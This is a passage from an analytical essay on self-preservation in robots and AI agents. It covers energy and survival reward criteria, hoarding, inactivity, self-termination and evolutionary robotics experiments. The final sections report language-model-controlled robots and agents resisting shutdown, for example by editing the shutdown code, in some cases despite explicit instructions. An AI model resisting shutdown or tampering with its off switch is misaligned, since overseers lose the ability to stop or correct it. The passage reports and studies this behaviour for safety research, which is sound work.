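Neither side clearly wins on the instrumental question, since Russell is right about his model and LeCun is right that the motive ends with the task, if the task does end. LeCun added that no AI system of the time was really autonomous, because systems learned to optimise an objective in advance and then carried out the task without reference to it. That describes the vacuum cleaner well, but it is less reassuring about a robot trained with an off switch and a survival bonus, because training would reward avoiding the switch and the finished program could keep doing so. His observation is also dated. Chin reviews staged tests from 2024 onwards in which programs built on language models interfered with their own shutdown.

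Most of LeCun and Zador's case no longer applies when a designer builds in a survival criterion, because their central premise was that nobody had done so. Their contrast with natural selection also fails for robots that evolve under selection by survival. LeCun further maintained that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. The delivery robot, with 41 points at stake from the parcel and 10 from the bonus, is a counterexample to this as a general rule. But anyone who accepts LeCun's claim should worry more about a built-in criterion than about Russell's coffee robot.

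Their remaining claim is that designers can add safeguards and correct an objective when it causes trouble. LeCun considered this much easier with machines than with people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. That is true if the robot doesn't resist the change. But suppose a robot plans with its present reward and can foresee that an edit would make it accept being switched off. It could then lose up to 10 points from the edit, the same amount it would lose from being switched off.

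## Formal arguments about energy criteria: hoarding, inactivity and seeking to stop

A survival bonus is the same at any level of charge, so a designer who wants the robot to manage its energy can instead reward it for holding a large store or penalise it for every unit it spends. A robot rewarded for its store tends to take more energy than it needs for its work. Penalising spending tends to make the robot do less work than its users need, and under some conditions it scores highest by stopping altogether.

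### How large a store is enough

Suppose a robot starts with $B$ units of stored energy. At each step it gains one unit with probability $p=0.55$ or loses one with probability $q=0.45$, and it stops permanently when the store reaches zero. This is the gambler's ruin problem, which Sigman (2009) applies to an insurance company whose reserve rises or falls by one dollar a day.

To run out, the store must fall by one unit, then by another, $B$ times in all. Let $x$ be the chance that it ever falls by one unit. It does so on the first step with probability $q$. Otherwise it rises and must then fall twice, so $x=q+px^2$. The solution below 1 is $x=q/p$, which gives

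$$\Pr(\text{the store ever runs out})=\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{B}=\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{B}$$

The risk is about 13 per cent with 10 units, 1.8 per cent with 20 and 0.004 per cent with 50. Each further unit removes about 18 per cent of the remaining risk, so no finite store eliminates it. A robot that only minimises this risk always gains by collecting another unit, so it has no reason to stop.

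The result changes if collecting reduces the work the robot gets done. Suppose the robot values never running out at 1,000 points and loses 1 point of work for each unit it gathers before setting out. It then stops at 26 units, or at 38 if survival is worth 10,000 points. Multiplying the value of survival by ten therefore adds only about a dozen units. In this model, a robot that values survival very highly gathers more than it needs, but it hoards without limit only if survival has absolute priority over work.

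The case is harder in poor surroundings, where the two probabilities are swapped. The robot will then certainly run out of energy, as Sigman notes for any $p$ of 0.5 or less. Each extra unit the robot stores only delays this, by an average of ten steps, however much it already has. So if the robot values each step equally and the first unit is worth storing, every later unit is too.

### A battery with a fixed capacity

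Real batteries fill up. If the store can't exceed $N$ units, any gain at full charge is lost, and the robot will run out eventually even with $p=0.55$. From any level there is some chance of $N$ losses in a row, and over unlimited time such a run is certain to occur. The robot can only postpone it. Starting from a full battery, the average number of steps until it runs out is

$$T_N=\frac{1}{p-q}\left[\frac{p}{p-q}\left(\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{N}-1\right)-N\right]$$

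This comes to about 254 steps for a capacity of 10 units, 2,788 for 20 and 1.25 million for 50. If each step lasts an hour, these are 11 days, almost four months and 143 years. Once its battery is full, the robot can't collect any more energy, so the criterion favours a larger battery. A robot that can fit a second pack, or request one from its owners, has a reason to do so.

The formula leaves out the drawbacks of storage. A bigger battery is heavier, and a heavier robot uses more energy to do the same work. Suppose that increasing the capacity from 20 to 30 units lowers the chance of a gain from 0.55 to 0.52. The average life then falls from 2,788 steps to about 2,512, so the upgrade has made the robot less safe. Charging also takes time away from patrolling, and keeping the battery full may make it age faster, which shrinks $N$. Any of these drawbacks could give the robot a sensible place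 to stop, though the right place depends on the hardware. A designer who leaves them out of the reward can't expect the robot to take them into account.

The random walk also gives the robot no choices, whereas a real one could stay on its charger. If nothing but the level of charge counts, staying there is the best policy. (Caps and set points, which limit the value of further charge, are a matter for design.)

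Finally, the model assumes that the robot knows its odds of survival. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, an idealised learner that no real computer could run. They prove that each time AIXI survives a risk of death, it becomes more confident that its surroundings are safe, because only its death would be evidence against this. A robot that judged danger only by whether it had survived so far would hoard less energy over time, perhaps too little. A battery gauge should help, because it lets the robot learn from near misses.

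### Two robots and one charger

A robot that builds a large store can also leave less energy for another. Suppose two robots charge once at the same dock before leaving for a site where each robot's store follows the random walk above, with no upper limit. The dock can deliver 40 units before they leave. If they share, each gets 20. If one takes all it can, it gets 30 and the other gets 10. If both try to take all they can, they block each other at the dock, 10 units go undelivered, and each gets 15. The table gives each robot's chance of never running out, with robot A's first.

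| | B takes 20 units | B takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes 20 units** | 98.2%, 98.2% | 86.6%, 99.8% |
| **A takes all it can** | 99.8%, 86.6% | 95.1%, 95.1% |

Each robot is safer if it takes all it can, whatever the other does, so both end up at 95.1 per cent when they could have had 98.2. This is a commons problem, in which each user of a shared resource has a reason to overuse it and all of them lose as a result. When A takes 10 units from B's share, A gains less than two percentage points and B loses more than eleven, because extra energy helps a robot far more when it has little.

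A fleet owner might try to solve this by having each robot maximise the sum of the two chances. Sharing is then stable, because if one robot stops sharing, the sum falls from 196.4 to 186.3. But if A expects B to take all it can, A still does better by doing the same, because the sum is then 190.1 instead of 186.3. The robots would therefore need a way to coordinate, such as a charging schedule. The table covers only a single visit, and robots that meet at the dock every night could learn to take turns. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real robots compete in this way.

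### When standing still is the best policy

None of this arises with an energy-saving criterion, which gives no credit for stored energy. Its typical failure is inactivity. Take a patrol robot that earns 1 point for each step it drives. Driving uses 5 units of energy and standing uses 1, and each unit costs $\lambda$ points. Driving is better if

$$1-5\lambda>-\lambda,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \lambda<0.25$$

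With an energy penalty of $\lambda=0.2$, driving earns 0 points a step and standing loses 0.2, so the robot patrols. At $\lambda=0.3$, driving loses 0.5 and standing loses 0.3, so the robot stays where it is. It has learned correctly, but the penalty is set too high for patrolling to be the better choice.

A learning robot can also get stuck standing still at a much lower $\lambda$. Early in training it moves clumsily, and might use the same 5 units of energy for only 0.2 points of useful progress. At $\lambda=0.1$, moving then loses 0.3 points a step and standing still loses 0.1. Competent driving would earn 0.5 points a step, but the robot may never practise enough to discover this.

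In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) study a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The program penalizes both the angle of lean and the motor's effort. Besides the balancing solution, there is a false one in which the pendulum hangs down and the motor does nothing. A larger penalty on effort makes the difference between the two solutions smaller relative to their surroundings, so the search is more likely to settle on the false one. They observe that the equivalent in a simulated humanoid is lying on the ground.

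Engineers who train four-legged robots have a common remedy for robots that learn to stand still to avoid penalties, which is to increase the penalties gradually during training. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) rewarded a robot for walking forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and subtracted nine penalties, including ones for motor work, foot slip and jerky motion. With the full penalties from the start, the robot learned to stay in place, so they began with very small penalties and raised them gradually. They took this method from *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), which recommends choosing the starting level to prevent an "initial tendency to stand still". *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem and raises the penalties from zero to full strength.

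The remedy's success suggests that the robots got stuck standing still during learning, and that walking was still worthwhile under the final penalties. Energy was only one of several penalties, so the inactivity can't be attributed to energy alone.

*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives energy a larger role. Its reward combines a term for walking straight at a target speed, a penalty of 0.04 points per unit of motor power, and a survival bonus. The robot first learned to stand still, around round 500 of 15,000, and only then began to walk, although walking scored far better than standing still under this reward. At the lowest target speed, the finished policy used 30.7 units of energy per metre. If those are joules, the penalty took about 0.4 points from each step, while the speed term and the bonus together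 gave about 7.

The penalty also helped by stopping the simulated robots from tapping their feet at a high frequency that could burn out real motors. Instead, they walked, trotted or bounced depending on the target speed. At the lowest speed, they used about a third of the energy per metre that a standard controller needed.

Partial inactivity is harder to notice than a robot that never moves. *LoComposition* (2026) trained a four-legged robot with a range of energy penalties. It learned to walk at every penalty level tested, which counts against the idea that energy penalties usually lead to complete inactivity. But higher penalties made it less likely to spend the energy needed for difficult ground, so it crossed less of it. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) started from a robot that had already learned to climb without an energy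 penalty, then trained five copies at different penalty levels. In episodes where the robot climbed exactly one step, average energy use fell from 740 joules with no penalty to 505 at the highest penalty. The comparison holds the number of steps fixed because a robot that climbed less would otherwise look efficient. Owners could make that mistake if they judge a patrol robot by its electricity bill.

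A penalty can also make a robot put off its work. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot received its main reward for being at a target at the end of an episode and was penalized for moving on the way. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run, because discounting shrinks later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a run by 100 steps reduces a 10-point penalty to about 3.7 points, while the reward at the end stays the same. The remedy was a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

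### When stopping is better than continuing

So far the patrol robot has had no way to stop its losses. Now give it an off switch that it can press itself, and a survival bonus of $b=0.1$ points per step. It earns nothing and uses no energy while it is off. If it uses $e$ units per step and earns a task reward of $r$, staying on is worth

$$\frac{r+b-\lambda e}{1-\gamma}$$

in total, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The discount factor affects the size of this sum but not its sign. For an idle robot $r$ is zero, so it avoids being switched off if the bonus exceeds the energy penalty and seeks it if the bonus falls short. The table shows the points per step for the same robot at four prices.

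| Price of energy, $\lambda$ | Driving | Standing | Best policy during the patrol | Best policy after the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Drive | Stand and stay on |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | Drive | Switch off |
| 0.23 | −0.05 | −0.13 | Switch off | Switch off |
| 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.20 | Switch off | Switch off |

The robot in the second row works while there is work and then switches itself off, which seems to be what owners want. This requires a price between 0.1 and 0.22, and the upper limit depends on the floor. On a thick carpet, driving might use 6 units a step. At a price of 0.20, each step would then lose 0.1 points, and the robot would quit in the middle of its patrol. On a smooth floor, each further step of the patrol earns 0.1 points at that price, so the robot still has a reason to resist being switched off before it finishes.

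Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised agent that knows how its world works. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly end it, provided it can still earn something. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore turn an agent that protects itself into one that seeks its own end. The subtraction has this effect because being off still counts as zero. In a task that never ends, it would not change which policy is best.

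They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, whereas it might otherwise have kept improving itself. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end is hard. The patrol robot, for example, could end its losses just as well by driving down a flight of stairs as by pressing the switch.

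The same problem arises in training, because programs often end an attempt when the robot falls. Hämäläinen and colleagues find that if the pendulum task ends when the pendulum leans too far, and the program counts only penalties, a new false solution appears in which the motor pushes the pendulum over the limit. Adding either a penalty for ending or a bonus for continuing reduces the problem, which they think researchers have emphasized too little.

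A survival bonus can keep a robot's reward from always being negative. Fu and colleagues set theirs at 20 times the target speed, which is 7.5 points at 0.375 metres per second. A robot that stands still loses 7.5 points for missing the target speed and gains 7.5 from the bonus, so standing earns about zero. Without the bonus, every step would score below zero however well the robot walked, and the robot could stop the losses by falling over.

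A bonus can itself encourage inactivity, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (2021) criticises a common walking reward that gives 1 point per step even to a robot that has fallen or isn't moving. Its modified reward withholds the point from a falling robot. This produced more active walking in preliminary experiments, but a robot that stands upright and does nothing still gets the point.

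An agent that seeks to end an attempt does not necessarily complete the task. In one imitation task in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, an attempt could end in several ways, only some of which counted as success. Agents with negative rewards succeeded less often on this task than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative.

### The textbook grid world

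A small example from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, shows both extremes and the cases between them. A robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns, with one blocked square and two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1, so a robot passing the −1 exit may slip into it. Entering any other square gives a fixed reward $R$, which corresponds to $b-\lambda e$ for the patrol robot.

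Gao's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021) give the best policy for five values or ranges of $R$, with some gaps between them.

| Reward per step, $R$ | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Make for the nearest exit, in most squares even if it is the bad one |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest way to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the safer way round to the good exit, with a little risk in some squares |
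| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Avoid all risk of the bad exit, however long it takes |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |

Gao justifies the small negative reward by the time and energy each move takes, so it works as an energy penalty. A moderate penalty makes the robot hurry, and a smaller one makes it careful. In the fourth row, it is so careful that when it is next to the bad exit, it pushes against the blocked square and waits to slip sideways, because any other move might take it out by the wrong exit.

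If the good exit stands for a finished delivery, a robot with a positive reward per step never delivers. Its behavior changes exactly at zero because the example doesn't discount later rewards, so even a tiny positive reward eventually adds up to more than the 1 point for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot beside the good exit would leave if $R$ were below 0.01.

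## Experiments with robots that evolve or learn under survival and energy criteria

The calculations so far mostly describe the best policy for a given reward. A real robot uses whatever policy its training or evolution finds, and its wheels slip and its sensors misread. Experiments can show whether such robots recharge, hoard or get in each other's way. Researchers have studied recharging thoroughly, but they have done little work on hoarding and almost none on how robots respond to an off switch.

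### Energy as a teacher

A robot can learn from measurements of its own energy use without anybody scoring its behaviour. In *Robot Learning and Self-Sufficiency* (Birk, 1998), a real robot learned from two energy signals. One measured the robot's efficiency over whole cycles of work and recovery. This signal is too slow to teach basic movements, because a poor total for a cycle doesn't identify the movements that caused it. Birk therefore added a fast signal, based on short-term changes in energy consumption, which he compares to pain. A robot that pushes against a wall draws more current than one that rolls freely, so a sudden rise in consumption often indicates a problem.

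With both signals, the robot learned which sensor readings to connect to which movements. It learned to avoid obstacles by touch and infrared, and to recharge by heading for a light. This shows that a robot can learn basic skills from energy signals, though the experiment did not compare them with other teaching signals. The fast signal would presumably work less well in a job that takes force, such as moving heavy crates, because it would penalize the robot for drawing the high current the work requires.

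The University of Tsukuba's *Survival Robot* project began in 2006. Its outdoor robots measure the current flowing into and out of the battery for every action, and they learn which strategies preserve their energy. The team expects energy balance to be the "universal evaluation function" for a robot, which makes it a single global criterion. A patrol robot that evaluated its actions by energy balance alone would have a reason to stay on its charger instead of patrolling. The project description reports no trials.

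A robot can learn to manage its energy separately from learning what its user prefers. In *Robot self-preservation and adaptation to user preferences in game play* (Castro-González, Amirabdollahian and colleagues, 2011), one level of the program learned in simulation to manage energy, and the researchers then transferred the result to a real robot. Another level learned the user's preferences through contact with people. In principle, engineers can retrain one level without changing the other, but they still have to decide which level takes priority when the user wants another game and the battery is low.

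Lola Cañamero and her colleagues developed robots that respond to deficits in their essential variables without being able to read those variables, according to *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023). A deficit releases a simulated hormone, which changes what the robot perceives and how strongly it acts. Lones, one of Cañamero's colleagues, has since used homeostasis to drive a robot's learning and development, in *Homeostasis Driven Learning and Development in an Autonomous Robot* (2025).

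### A battery that stays too full

Berto and colleagues also ran their own experiment relevant to hoarding. They simulated an agent on a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations. The agent's battery held 50 units of energy and had a set point of 30. The agent earned 1 point per step at the set point, and lost 1 point for each unit below it and half a point for each unit above it. Three versions of the agent differed only in their energy use, which was 0.1, 1 or 3 units per step. Starting from the set point, they could go 300, 30 and 10 steps without charging. Each version trained for 25,000 episodes in each condition, apparently only once, and then had 50 tests of up to 8,000 steps.

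In one environment, every station supplied 3 units per step. The slow agent mostly stayed at the set point or a little under it, and the middle one stayed slightly above. The fast agent used as much as a station supplied, so it could hold its charge but never raise it, and it was typically below the set point. In another environment, the stations supplied 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. The fast agent settled at the 4-unit station, gained 1 unit per step, and in many tests kept its battery full. Berto and colleagues conclude that an agent whose survival is at risk "plays safe and keeps itself as fed as possible", with little concern for equilibrium.

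This looks like the hoarding that the random-walk model predicts, but I would not be quick to accept it as such.

The fast agent stayed inside a station in both environments, and whether its battery held level or filled up depended on the station. The reward did not favour a full battery, since the agent lost 10 points per step at 50 units. It could have kept its charge between 30 and 33 units, and lost only half a point per step on average, by repeatedly spending three steps inside the strongest station and one step outside.

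The agent was poorly equipped to learn this because its inputs included the size of the deviation from the set point but not the direction. Having 10 units too many produced the same input as having 10 too few. A rule such as "leave the station when the deviation is large" would correct an overfull battery, but it would also send out an agent that was about to run flat. The experiment shows that a learning agent can overfill its battery under a reward that penalises overfilling, but because the agent lacked this information, it doesn't establish that a threat to survival makes a robot hoard.

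In further runs, the agents also received between 1 and 4 points for being at a station, whatever their charge. When all stations supplied 3 units, the middle agent had stayed close to its set point without this bonus. With the bonus, it spent most of its time at the stations with the largest bonuses and held a high charge in many tests. The fast agent's behavior hardly changed. Although the bonus wasn't a task reward, adding one to a drive should have a similar effect, because the robot can then gain by letting its charge move away from the set point.

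### Recharging that nobody rewarded

Evolution can produce robots that recharge themselves even when recharging isn't rewarded. The idea of evolving a machine's controller goes back to Alan Turing in the 1950s, according to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, and the first experiments with autonomous robots followed in the early 1990s. One of the best known is Floreano and Mondada's 1996 experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*. They used a Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres. The room's only light came from a lamp tower in one corner of the arena, above a black patch that served as the charger.

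The robot was real but its battery was simulated. With the real battery, which needs half an hour to charge, the experiment would have taken about six years instead of ten days. A full simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled at once when the robot crossed the patch. Each control program had the robot to itself until the battery ran out, or for 150 steps at most. At every step it scored

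$$\Phi=V(1-i)$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels and $i$ is the strongest reading from the proximity sensors, both between 0 and 1. A program therefore scored by driving fast and keeping away from walls. It scored nothing on the patch, and nothing for having a charged battery. But the points added up over its life, so a program that drove equally well for 150 steps scored three times as much as one that stopped at 50.

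After 240 generations, the best program drove the robot around at nearly full speed and brought it back to the charging patch with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for roughly five more steps. The robot then turned and left. In tests from four positions, it avoided the patch when the battery was full and drove straight to it when the battery was nearly empty. From some starting positions it missed the patch, usually by a few millimetres.

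This is instrumental self-preservation in a physical robot. The score included no survival bonus or energy term, but self-preservation still emerged because a robot stopped scoring when its battery ran out. Floreano and Mondada describe such a measure as a general survival criterion. They also suggest dropping the score and copying the robots that live longest, which would select directly for survival.

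The robot didn't stay on the charger, because it scored nothing there and a single touch filled the battery. Slower charging would have tested hoarding better, since the robot would have had to choose how much energy to take. Still, the result suggests that a robot will charge only briefly if charging interrupts the work it is scored on.

Floreano and Mondada repeated the result with different starting programs in about 150 generations. When obstacles were present from the beginning, the robot never learned to reach the charger regularly. When the researchers added them later, in a run of almost 1,000 hours, the best programs found the charger from only a few starting positions. In a follow-up without obstacles, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano found that programs that had evolved to recharge adjusted very quickly to important changes in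 their surroundings.

### Selection by survival and selection for work

If survival alone decides which programs spread, the robots' owners need another way to get useful work from them. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) proposed one in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*. They simulated 100 small robots in an arena about 330 robot lengths across and ran each version of the experiment 64 times. The robots could collect green and red pucks, and each colour counted as a separate task.

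In an experiment by Haasdijk and colleagues, each robot drives around for a fixed time and then stops to become an "egg". Other robots that pass close by send it copies of their programs. At the end of the egg phase, the robot selects one of these, changes it slightly and starts driving again with it. In the earlier system on which the experiment builds, there were no eggs. Robots exchanged programs whenever they came close to each other, and each later picked its next program at random from those it had received, so a program could spread only by making its robot meet many others. Haasdijk and colleagues also added credits for collecting pucks, and each egg favours programs with more credits. Credits of a scarcer colour are worth more, so if the programs in an egg have 30 green credits and 10 red ones between them, a red credit is worth three times as much as a green one.

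The robots learned to collect pucks without becoming worse at spreading their programs, and the weighting kept the swarm from neglecting one colour. However, the two aims were easy to combine in this arena because a robot that moves around a lot both meets more eggs and drives over more pucks. Haasdijk and colleagues recognise that a task can conflict with survival in other settings, for example if it drains the battery or keeps robots out of contact. Their robots all lived for about the same fixed time, so selection acted on the programs rather than the robots.

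The method also gives survival priority over work. An egg can select only from the programs that reach it, so a robot that collects hundreds of pucks but reaches no egg leaves no copies, while one that collects none leaves a copy if it is an egg's only visitor. If the owners could also switch robots off during their lives, selection would favour any program that happened to keep its robot away from the owners, because a robot that is off reaches no eggs. This would be true even if no program represented the switch. The experiment's fixed lifetimes excluded this possibility.

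Bredeche and Eiben were aware of the general problem. *Adaptive Collective Systems* (2013), which they wrote with Anderson and two others, covers groups that adapt without a set objective, including future robots that mine the deep sea. The book describes adaptive collective systems as "possibly out of control" and in need of steering.

### One energy supply for many robots

In the 1990s, Luc Steels and his colleagues in Brussels built a robot ecosystem in which work was meant to help the robots survive. The charging station shared a limited supply of electricity with boxes that contained lamps. A robot that knocked against a box dimmed the lamp inside for a while, which left more electricity for charging. The knocking stood for work and the extra electricity for wages. But a robot could also charge with electricity that another robot's work had made available. The ecosystem was a test bed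 for a series of studies, so there is no single result to report.

Even without such free riding, a shared charger can take up much of a group's time. Kernbach's *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (2011) describes swarms of up to 50 real micro-robots, each with a battery that lasts about an hour and a quarter. When the battery falls below 3.2 volts, a robot drops its current task and has three to five minutes to find a charger. At 4.0 volts the battery is 80 to 85 per cent full, and the robot counts as "satisfied" and can give up its place to another.

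Charging takes about as long as the activity it powers, so a robot can work for at most half of the time. A robot on its own nearly reaches this limit, working 27 to 29 minutes per hour. Robots in swarms worked between 11 minutes per hour, mostly with hand-written strategies, and 20 minutes, with strategies based on animal behaviour. Kernbach gives these figures as ranges and does not state the number of runs. He explains that well-charged robots can block the charger for those that need it, and that a crowd can form around it. In one experiment, several robots ran out of power near the charger and formed a barrier across the arena that cut the others off from the charger.

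Unlike the robots in the two-robot model, Kernbach's robots followed fixed voltage levels and placed no value on extra charge, so removing a survival bonus isn't enough to prevent this kind of congestion. The barrier is also a good reason to let a low battery override the task, since a robot that runs out of power in the wrong place can stop the others from working. Kernbach hoped that robots would eventually join into a larger body and step over such a barrier, but he had so far tested the docking mechanism on only 13 prototypes.

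Competition can also affect what robots reveal. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), groups of ten simulated robots searched an arena for a food source. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near a poison source, which looked the same from a distance. The robots could also emit blue light without losing points. The highest-scoring fifth of robots across all 100 groups supplied the programs for the next generation. The researchers ran the experiment for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

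At first the robots lit up at random. As they got better at finding the food, more of them gathered around it, so the blue light there became brighter and attracted others. Only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Programs that made robots emit less light near the food therefore did better. From about generation 50, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and in the last ten generations 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food. Some light remained because the robots responded less to it as it became less informative, so emitting less of it then brought little advantage.

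Concealment evolved, although nobody had rewarded it, because each robot scored only for its own feeding and places at the food were limited. The food gave points rather than energy, and no robot could run out of power, so the experiment is evidence more about competition than about survival. The same effect could appear in a robot fleet if its owners relied on signals that lower the sender's own score, such as a report that a charger is free.

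Mitri and colleagues mixed the robots into new groups in every generation, so a robot gained nothing by helping its neighbours. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes work with other arrangements, in which robots give up part of their own chance of survival to help those they share information with.

### Escaping from threats

Self-preservation could also help a robot do its job, for example by protecting a delivery from thieves. Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, tested this in a simulation in which a drone chases a delivery rover. The rover computes a risk score from the drone's distance, sound and speed and its own battery level, all weighted equally. When the score passes a threshold, the rover flees by driving towards its destination at twice its normal speed. In a fuller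 version, at higher scores, it can also zigzag or head for a refuge.

The researchers generated 150 sets of starting positions and ran each one with every version of the rover, both against a drone that never stopped chasing it and against one that turned back to save its battery. The table omits the few runs in which the rover was not captured and did not reach its destination.

| Drone | Rover's protective behaviour | Deliveries out of 150 | Captures out of 150 |
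|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives up | None | 138 | 11 |
| Never gives up | Fleeing only | 138 | 12 |
| Never gives up | Fleeing, zigzagging and refuge | 116 | 32 |
| Turns back | None | 145 | 5 |
| Turns back | Fleeing only | 145 | 2 |
| Turns back | Fleeing, zigzagging and refuge | 143 | 6 |

None of the protective behaviours increased the number of deliveries. Against the persistent drone, fleeing saved 6 of the 11 rovers that would otherwise have been captured, but it led to the capture of 7 that would otherwise have delivered. The fuller version reduced deliveries by 22 and nearly tripled the captures. The route to the refuge sometimes took rovers closer to the drone, and some rovers went back and forth between refuge and destination until the drone caught up.

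Chiu and colleagues base their more favourable conclusion mainly on distance. Among rovers that the persistent drone didn't capture, 114 of 138 ended up farther from it when they could flee than when they had no protection. But fleeing doubled the rover's speed and occurred in 148 of the 150 runs. A rover that always drove fast might have done as well, but the study didn't include one. The best evidence that self-preservation helped the task is the fall from 5 captures to 2 when the drone turned back, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

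The risk score also doesn't depend on who is approaching. The general method lets designers include "proximity to good users", but the tested version left this out. A rover that used the same score for everything that moved might drive away from a technician who walked up quickly to switch it off.

### The missing off switch

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when a robot stopped. Floreano and Mondada ended each program's turn after 150 steps, Haasdijk and colleagues gave their robots fixed lifetimes, and Berto and colleagues ended their tests after 8,000 steps. The robots could not sense the end approaching or delay it. So neither learning nor selection could produce resistance to shutdown, and its absence is not evidence that the robots would have let someone switch them off.

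The robots and their worlds were also very simple. The Khepera's program had twelve inputs and five internal units, and Haasdijk's robots had 54 adjustable numbers. Berto's agent could move in four directions or stand still. Programs of this size can learn to find a charger, but they have little capacity to represent an owner, a switch and the connection between them.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a well-known early set of small simulated test environments published by DeepMind researchers in 2017, did include an off switch. In one environment, an agent has to cross a square on the way to its goal, where it has a one in two chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by making a detour to a button that disables the interruption. The agent loses a few points by taking the detour but loses the whole reward for reaching the goal if it is interrupted, so the reward favours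 pressing the button. The researchers tried two standard learning programs on the full set of environments and reported that neither solved them satisfactorily. The agent had no battery and earned no survival bonus, so the environment tests only instrumental self-preservation, whereas Berto's agents, six years later, had a survival drive but no off switch.

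## Tests of robots controlled by language models

A language model has learned from text that describes computers, owners and off switches, so researchers don't have to teach it that pressing a button can end its work. They can put the model in charge of a robot, let it see somebody press the button, and count how often it interferes with the shutdown.

### From camera images to commands

A language model takes in text, often with images, and produces text, so a robot needs software to turn that text into movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple arrangement for a small wheeled robot. The software sends the model camera pictures and a map. The model writes out some reasoning and picks one command from a short list, such as driving a given distance, going to a point on the map, checking the battery or returning to the dock. The robot carries out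 the command, and the cycle repeats. Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind add a second model for robots with arms or legs. The language model plans the steps, and the second model turns each step into joint movements.

Language models can also give robots much more detailed commands. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robot bodies, including a real four-legged one, at levels down to direct motor commands. Anthropic has also tested whether its model Claude can train a separate machine-learning model to control a four-legged robot.

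Designers of robots controlled by language models usually give the model a job in words instead of building in a survival bonus or a battery set point. Tests of these robots therefore mainly concern instrumental self-preservation.

### A robot dog and its shutdown button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a technical report from February 2026, tests whether a robot controlled by a language model lets people switch it off. The group gave a language model control of a real robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model saw through the robot's camera and issued movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down on its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to keep the robot running, for example by changing the code that handled the shutdown. It resisted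 in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and in 52 of 100 in simulation.

The real robot resisted in three of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. If it resisted as often as the simulated robot, it would still do so in three or fewer of ten trials about one time in seven. The results therefore don't show that a model is more cautious when it controls a physical machine.

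Palisade Research also tried an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. This made resistance less common, but some remained in the simulated trials.

The model could affect its off switch because Palisade Research had left the shutdown code accessible to it. If the button had cut the power to the motors directly, changing the code would not have disabled it. A model could also make the same change to the code without a robot, so this part of the test provides little evidence about the effect of having a body.

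Shutting down the robot would also have ended the patrol, so the model had an instrumental reason to prevent the shutdown. To find out whether there was any other reason, researchers would have to press the button after the patrol was over.

### Unfinished work or unclear instructions

Experiments without a robot have come closer to separating the two. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from the same line of research at Palisade, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. The model works through a few arithmetic problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warns that asking for the next problem will shut the computer down. If the model allows the shutdown, it can't finish the task.

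Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism, at widely different rates. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly instructed not to. In early trials that Chin describes, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown and in 7 of 100 when it had one.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing text a developer places before a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for robots, because the system prompt is the obvious place for a rule that should apply to every task. The wheeled robot in *Butter-Bench*, for example, gets its name, role and general instructions there.

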